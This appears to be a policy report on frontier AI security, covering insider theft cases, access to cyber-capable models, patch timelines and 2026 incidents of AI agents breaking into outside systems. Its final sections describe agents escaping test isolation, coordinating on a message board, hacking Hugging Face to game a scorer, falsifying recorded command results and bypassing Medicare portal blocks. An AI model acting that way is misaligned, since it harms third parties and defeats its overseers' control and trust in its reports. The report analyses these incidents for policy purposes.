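Public evidence is too thin to place each developer on this scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use a parallel set of levels for training methods, wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels and could probably begin on those of the third. Probably no developer has reached SL5, since even a proposed standard for it is new. Two criminal cases provide more concrete evidence, but only about insiders.

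### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had lived in the United States since 2010, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. A later indictment counted more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He took knowledge of how to build the machines that train AI models, which is closer to a training method than to a set of weights.

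While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Zhisuan said in a document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and only needed to "replicate and upgrade it". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said an intern used Ding's identity card at Google while Ding was in China, to make it look as if Ding was at work.

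In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

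Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they do not restore what the judge overturned.

The case is good evidence that an insider can take valuable secrets from a very rich company for almost a year. It is weaker evidence of state espionage, although a government can benefit from stolen technology even if it didn't order the theft.

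### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Investigators think it had been there for about two days. On 5 October security staff found a similar device in a bag belonging to Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The FBI arrested him four days later. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

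Prosecutors allege that a Saudi engineer at OpenAI made dozens of recordings of company meetings during September. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, adds that he allegedly photographed the confidential terms of a deal with another company. He also allegedly used an OpenAI tool to search for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. If the allegations are true, he was at least partly seeking information about OpenAI's partners. Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'* reports that OpenAI said it had found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

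Senior officials at first described the case as a national security matter. FBI Director Kash Patel said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to displace American leadership, although Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. Prosecutors opposing bail in October pointed to Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

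By late November the government was claiming less. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, though they also said his computer contained trade-secret material. The judge, Alex Tse, said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, as Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) quotes his lawyer as saying he has "no special or covert ties" to the Saudi government.

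No official has named a state sponsor. But if prosecutors are right about the recordings, someone used a crude device to listen to confidential meetings for weeks before the company noticed.

### Have foreign spies already got in?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the national security risks of AI, write in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier laboratories. They conclude that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures them. They fear that China will wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, steal what it needs to reproduce the work, sabotage the company and give the technology to Chinese developers.

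They also argue that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does, because China spies on American companies and American agencies do not. If so, the critics' worry that government knows too little about these companies would apply only to Washington.

Harris and Harris draw on more than 100 interviews with laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and other specialists, most of them unnamed. In their earlier research, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company's leaders knew China had probably penetrated the company, but said he was guessing and had no direct knowledge.

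The report's public examples are real, but they do not justify the words "almost certainly" and "all". The report cites a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, but that shows only an attempt. It also cites Ding, whose espionage convictions a judge has since overturned, and Chinese hackers who obtained a key to Microsoft's cloud data, which is a serious breach but not a theft of model weights. Parts of the report are redacted, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain stronger evidence.

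The claim may still be true. RAND notes that most groups of the kind states sponsor operate for years before anyone discovers them, and that intruders have breached American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which invest heavily in security. China has probably got into at least one frontier developer. But "penetrated" could mean anything from one compromised email account to a complete copy of the best model, and the public evidence supports a minor breach much better than a major one. Chinese open-weight models still trail the American frontier by months, but this does not rule out theft, because a government with stolen weights would probably use them in secret.

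### Foreign-born staff

Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese Communist Party obtains intelligence through people's family and financial ties to mainland China. A researcher with parents in China may face pressure that colleagues without family there do not, however loyal he is to his employer. Kremer also worries about foreign nationals at AI companies. Ding and Alfozan were both foreign citizens, but two cases are little evidence of how often foreign employees steal, because nobody has compared them with the thousands who do not.

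If foreign nationals are a large fraction of the researchers at American companies, excluding them would remove much of the talent on which those companies' lead depends. Some of these researchers would go to work for Chinese developers and take with them the training methods they had spent years learning, which the policy was supposed to keep in America.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Harris and Harris themselves say that China's sources include American citizens, and people of any nationality can be bribed. Suspicion based on origin does harm too. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, after critics complained that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. An employee who expects suspicion whatever he does may be slower to report an approach from a foreign agent.

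The better policy is to control access by role. If no single employee can copy the weights or see the whole of an important method, this protects the company from a spy, a resentful American and a careless executive. Individual vetting can still consider real pressures, such as debts or threats to relatives. Some insider risk will remain, because some employees need to know secrets to do their jobs and could leak them.

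### Fewer sites to guard, but richer ones

Having fewer AI developers gives a foreign state fewer targets, but it also lets the state put more effort into each. Suppose that a state has a one in ten chance of stealing from any given developer and needs to succeed only once. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 41% with five developers and more than 99% with fifty. If focusing on five developers raises its chance against each to three in ten, its overall chance rises to 83%. At six in ten, the overall chance is about 99%, and the benefit of having few developers has almost disappeared.

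These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that all developers are equally attractive targets, whereas most of the fifty would probably have weaker models. It also assumes that break-ins are independent, although a flaw at a shared cloud supplier could expose several developers at once. Still, a few large companies can afford elaborate security more easily than fifty small ones, and a government can give five companies closer help than it can give fifty. Having few developers therefore probably reduces the risk of theft, if they spend enough on security. State ownership would not remove the risk, since American intelligence agencies have been breached too.

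### Can a company in a race afford state-level security?

For the largest developers, lost speed is a bigger obstacle to strong security than money. Even an expensive security programme would cost little compared with OpenAI's computing budget. At the top two security levels for training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers who cannot talk freely about their work will make slower progress, and some will leave for a company with fewer rules.

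Weights are easier to protect in this respect, because most researchers can work without direct access to the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second. That would suit a company worried mainly about theft of a finished model, but it would leave the methods exposed to insiders. Protecting weights is still not entirely simple, because a company has to keep its models online for customers and cannot isolate them as an intelligence agency might.

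Companies have a commercial incentive to provide less security than the country needs. If tighter security slows a company's research, the company bears the whole loss, but it bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals a dangerous model. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Harris and Harris guessed that the company's leaders expected at most a light punishment for bad security, but expected to lose the race if they tightened it. He may be unfair to them, but they do face the incentive he describes.

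SL3 therefore looks affordable for any frontier developer, and SL4 looks possible for weights, though less convenient. A company probably cannot reach SL5 alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at the top two levels may not be achievable without government help, and Harris and Harris point out that data centres rely on Chinese-made components that American suppliers would need years to replace. Governments can share intelligence about attackers and vet staff. They could also require the same protections of every developer, so that careful companies would not fall behind their American competitors, though Chinese developers would not have to slow down.

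## What if a company gains a dangerous capability before the state can defend against it?

Even a company that prevents all theft of its models can leave the state exposed, because its own staff have any new capability first. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked senators what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers as capable as the best 1% of humans. Just over a year later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a smaller but similar advance. Its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had to decide who could have access to it, and American law did not require a licence to release it.

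### What Mythos Preview could do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model on a simulated company network and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The simulated attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

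AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was soon not the only company with this capability.

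Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders and none of the usual defensive tools. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not tell from the tests whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

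Many organisations spend little on security because they assume that attackers won't bother with them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will undermine this assumption by changing the economics of an attack. Such attacks might not amount to a national emergency, however. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He expects AI to change this mainly by easing the shortage of human experts.

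### Who received the model, and who was told

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, through the programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic reasoned that these organisations' systems make up a very large share of what attackers can target, so fixing them would protect many people who never used the model. A government would probably have drawn up a similar list. But Anthropic alone chose the partners, and many of them had been using the model for several weeks before the public learned of it.

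Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government before announcing the model, including some at the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so it may have had a head start of weeks over the others.

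The government and Anthropic gave different explanations for the decision not to release the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic said it had no plans for a general release and first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. Both accounts may be true, but Hassett described an agreement by the company, not a government order.

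Some government agencies had to ask for access to Mythos Preview. In mid-April they were still waiting for an answer while the White House and Anthropic discussed terms, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with the company made the talks harder.

By the end of the month, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected on grounds of security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing capacity was "not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after what it called close collaboration with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than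 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people.

### OpenAI limits a function instead of a model

OpenAI made a different choice five months later. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It began releasing Astra two days later, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, though OpenAI plans to widen access.

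This gives ordinary customers the benefits of a better model for writing, research and programming. But it depends much more on safeguards than restricting access does, as with Mythos Preview, because a criminal who gets around the safeguards has the dangerous capability. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos Preview. By September, OpenAI evidently thought its own were good enough. It may have been right, since safeguards can improve a good deal in four months, but again the company made the judgement itself.

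### Who has the authority to decide

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity that gave the government a formal role in reviewing AI models. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, a developer may ask the government whether a model's cyber abilities put it above a classified threshold. If the model is above it, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any outside partner receives the model, and the two may choose those partners together. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a company can decline to take part.

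The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above the threshold. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the detailed framework that followed. The public and much of the industry therefore do not know where the threshold lies or who the partners are. There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because a published test could help a foreign state judge its own models, but a hospital left off the list of partners cannot find out why or whom to ask.

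The government does have blunter powers, and later in June it used an export control directive to suspend access to two newer Anthropic models. Such a directive can stop a company from supplying a model, but the government still relies on the company's cooperation to get the model to the people who need it for defence. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said at a hearing that the federal government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models can do (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Although the government was not the last to understand Mythos Preview, it had no power to require early access.

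### A large advantage that does not last

Experts disagree about whether AI will do more to help people attack software or defend it. Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Bill Clinton, argued in 2025 that the first to gain these AI capabilities has an advantage either way, which he calls "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. Whoever is first can repair its own systems before anyone else can attack them, and can plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's software as a deterrent.

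Danzig was urging the Pentagon to move faster, and he was thinking of a state as the first to gain the capability. A company can help repair software flaws, but it cannot lawfully threaten a foreign power. Repairing flaws also conflicts with using them as weapons, because rivals often run the same software and a repaired flaw is useless as a weapon. When Anthropic helps repair a widely used operating system, it protects Chinese users too. An intelligence agency with the same model might have kept some of the flaws secret.

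The advantage ends when others gain the same capability. In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which includes tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. AISI has less confidence in the network comparison because it has only a few simulated networks.

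If the same lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against reading its figures as a forecast, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Defenders can still reasonably use four to seven months for planning and compare it with the time repairs take.

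To repair a software flaw, someone must check that it is real and report it, the software's maintainers must write a fix, and everyone who uses the software must install it. Anthropic reported on 22 May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). By custom, the person who finds a flaw waits up to 90 days before publishing it, so a slow maintainer might take that long. The other figures below are assumptions.

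| Stage | Quick case (days) | Slow case (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Check and report the flaw | 14 | 28 |
| Write the fix | 14 | 90 |
| Install it | 14 | 90 |
| Total | 42 | 208 |

Defenders finish with months to spare in the quick case, but in the slow case they barely finish within seven months and miss a four-month deadline by nearly three. Counting from the April announcement, the organisations that joined on 2 June had already lost eight weeks, which left them about 66 days under the four-month deadline and about 157 under the seven-month one.

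These figures are for one flaw, but by late May Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious, which suggests that nearly 3,900 of the total are. Anthropic had reported 530 to maintainers, who had fixed 75 in the 45 days since the announcement. At that rate, fixing 3,900 would take more than six years.

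That rate understates the pace of fixes, because most of the reports were recent and Anthropic probably missed some fixes that maintainers made quietly. But even at ten times that rate, the work would take nearly eight months. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Organisations that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a less capable public model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The months of warning are therefore much more useful to a large software company than to a hospital that runs old equipment and has nobody to install the fixes.

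Bruce Schneier, a security expert, doubts that outsiders should take Anthropic's figures at face value. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that the company withheld the details while asking for trust. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but it also benefits when people think its model is uniquely powerful. Independent auditors could inspect the evidence in private. AISI's tests already support the broader claim about the model's abilities.

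In the National Academies' review *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), American experts expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, but think defenders could gain the advantage later with investment and cooperation. The repair figures support the near-term forecast, because AI has sped up finding flaws much more than installing fixes.

### The senators' letter of November 2026

On 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote a letter mainly about this gap to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Task Force, a federal body on AI. They say that AI helps attackers exploit weaknesses faster than many organisations can respond, and that testing and installing a fix can take weeks or months (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They add that the country cannot "rely on individual companies" when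 the danger reaches every part of the digital economy.

The senators give four recent examples, some stronger than others. In the strongest, AI found old, serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites. Governments and companies took sites offline while they repaired the flaws, so even a successful defence disrupted services. A series of data breaches in Japan is also relevant, though the letter gives no details of how the attackers used AI. Another example is AI agents that get into bank customers' existing accounts without permission, which is a different problem from having too little time to repair flaws. In the last example, a Chinese model tried to contact a server in China during a test, but the senators themselves say that this does not establish malice.

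The senators want the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies. They ask for standards for defensive AI tools and the agents that use them, and for a national competition to shorten the time between finding a flaw and protecting people from it. They want the tools to reach hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as the largest technology companies. In May, 35 House members had already asked the White House to plan for a surge in newly discovered flaws, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*.

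The senators' claim about individual companies is correct, and Anthropic wrote in April that no single organisation could solve these problems. An AI developer can find a flaw in a hospital's software, but it cannot pay the hospital's technicians or order them to install the repair. However, the senators do not ask for the government to have the power to decide who receives a dangerous model. Even if Clayton did everything in their letter, the companies would still make that decision.

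### Biology

It is less certain that the dangerous capability exists in biology. Susan Rice said people had already demonstrated that AI can help design a deadly pathogen. But making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model's advice may not make up for a lack of skill.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested this with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025, and found no significant effect of AI on the main outcome. A trial is better evidence than an examination of the model alone, because a model can answer difficult questions correctly without enabling a beginner to do the work. The result suggests that those models did not make novices dramatically more capable.

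The trial does not show that the models had no effect. If the two groups were equal in size and 10% of novices succeeded without AI, about 28% would have to succeed with it for a trial of this size to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The trial could easily have missed a smaller but still worrying improvement. It also provides no evidence about models released since, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

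The trial also did not cover experts. Anthropic considered them in its June 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic both set that threshold and assessed its own model against it. The finding about well-resourced actors does not contradict the trial, because a trained team with a laboratory can use advice that a beginner cannot. Together, the evidence gives more reason to worry about a state programme or a well-funded group than about a lone amateur.

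A developer whose model crossed such a threshold in biology could restrict it, as Anthropic did with a model in April, but the delay might help defenders less than it would in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading American models on both biological and cyber tasks, and it refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A software company can fix a flaw in a few months, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine would usually take much longer.

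Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told a Senate hearing in July that the government and its national laboratories should use the biologists and nuclear weapons experts they already employ to test models before release (EIN Presswire, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Officials who know the classified details of past weapons programmes can ask questions that a company's staff would not know to ask.

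### Fewer developers, more time to prepare

More developers at the frontier would make this risk worse. Withholding a model works only while every other developer with a similar model also withholds it or has effective safeguards. A government can call two or three such developers in an afternoon, but if there were fifty, one would probably release the capability early, and defenders would have weeks to prepare instead of the months they need. Concentration therefore slows the spread of a dangerous capability, though the shorter lag AISI reports for open-weight models suggests that this effect is weaker than it was in 2025.

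A state developer would have clearer authority to warn banks and hospitals, and voters could hold somebody responsible for the choice. It would not have more people to write and install repairs, since most people who do that work are volunteers or work for private companies. It would also be tempted by Danzig's second use. One person familiar with the thinking of several American intelligence agencies told Defense One that the agencies wanted secure code but also wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks. An agency that wants both must decide which flaws to report and which to keep secret.

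The danger therefore comes mostly from the technology, but private ownership lets companies decide how to use the time before it spreads. Someone else could make that decision without the government taking over AI development. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might eventually run the work. In October, it introduced three levels of access to its most capable models for security teams, but they still have to apply to Anthropic.

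## Have companies lost control of their own systems?

Restricting who may use a dangerous model does not protect against the model itself acting without permission. In 2026, AI agents from several American companies got into other organisations' systems during testing or training, although nobody had told them to.

### Why an accident at a company is a security matter

Such an act can threaten national security even though no enemy is behind it. As with theft, much of the harm falls on others, perhaps in other countries. The victim also can't easily tell an accident from an attack.

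Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company, whose platform hosts AI models and data for other developers, had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

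Five days is a long time in a military crisis. If the agents had broken into a defence ministry during a confrontation with China, officials would probably have suspected China first. Tracing the attack might have misled them further, because the agents had already taken over an application belonging to another company's customer and could have launched the attack from it. This danger is so far hypothetical, but it does not require the AI or its developer to be malicious.

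### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, to decide what safeguards they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents in these tests had weaker safeguards than the company's public models and were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, they set up a shared message board, reached the internet and looked for answers to their test questions on other companies' systems. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity.

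At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and data on its platform. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

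Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had several earlier warnings. An internal OpenAI team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, and the agents were back on the internet the same day. The leaders handling that repair did not know about the message board. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, after an alert about its own network.

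Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the evidence looked like an attack. They then investigated the American company's accident with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers.

Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". That is a fair description of what happened in July, when the agents acted against the company's intentions and its first attempt to stop them failed within hours. OpenAI regained control once it understood the problem.

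### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, but they had misjudged the scorer. Many already had the answers they needed, and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained them, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

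The investigators found that agents deliberately falsified the recorded result of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases they saw were trials that were easy to notice, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a company that relies on such records to supervise its agents has reason to worry.

Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of METR's account. They took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded from their review the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Nearly all their data came from one week, although the agents had been using message boards since May. The findings are therefore good evidence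 of what the agents did that week, but the public still depends on OpenAI to explain how it let this happen.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would search a model's training data for similar behaviour and might remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

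Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, some as early as April. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious software package in the real public library for the Python programming language (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anadolu Agency reported that the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

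In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Google, too, has disclosed its agents' access to outside systems. The public accounts of these incidents are much less detailed than those of the Hugging Face attack, so the companies are hard to compare. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results can look worse than one that does neither.

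### How Australia found out

In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking a hacking test. After another agency's website blocked its access to some data, the agent tried the Medicare portal, was blocked there too, and found a way around the blocks.

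The agent copied internal files and unpublished statistics, which were totals for the whole country. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Jose and Thomas write that the incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

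| Date (2026) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 93 |
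| 22 September | OpenAI and the agency hold their first technical discussion | 96 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |

The usual count of 84 days runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the count is 83 days.

OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox for reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

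For the first 55 of the 98 days, neither side had noticed anything. OpenAI's silence accounts for 29 of the remaining days, and the Australian government's handling for 14. A legal duty to report would have shortened the 29 days but not the 55, because a company cannot report an incident it has not found. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that the companies alone decided whether to disclose, though OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

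The Australian government learned of the breach partly by luck. The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to review billions of past test and training runs, and the review uncovered the breach. If Hugging Face had been as slow to notice an intruder as the Australian portal's operators were, the government might still not know.

OpenAI has since improved its monitoring and reporting. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company now monitors tests as they happen. It took no more than 48 hours to notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That may well be true, but the government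 has only Anthropic's account to rely on.

Outsiders can find some incidents themselves, but they can't always tell whose agents were responsible. The research group Transluce identified three cases in May and June in which agents had looked for weaknesses in websites after failing to get information normally. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that Transluce saw no evidence of a successful break-in and linked only two of the cases to OpenAI.

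### Bad tests, or a danger that grows?

The incidents can look like ordinary mistakes by companies that set up their tests badly. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and given its agents tasks that may have been impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The damage was also limited. Albanese described the Medicare hack as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

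OpenAI has published reasoning in which an agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and still favoured continuing. This casts doubt on Fortune's (2026) conclusion that the AI did not know it was hacking and was only completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but someone has to rebuild a victim's servers whether or not the agent meant harm.

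Two other facts weaken the sceptical reading. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, so badly designed hacking tests cannot explain every incident. OpenAI also did not correct the problem promptly. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first forbidden internet access and the alert that led the company to the source.

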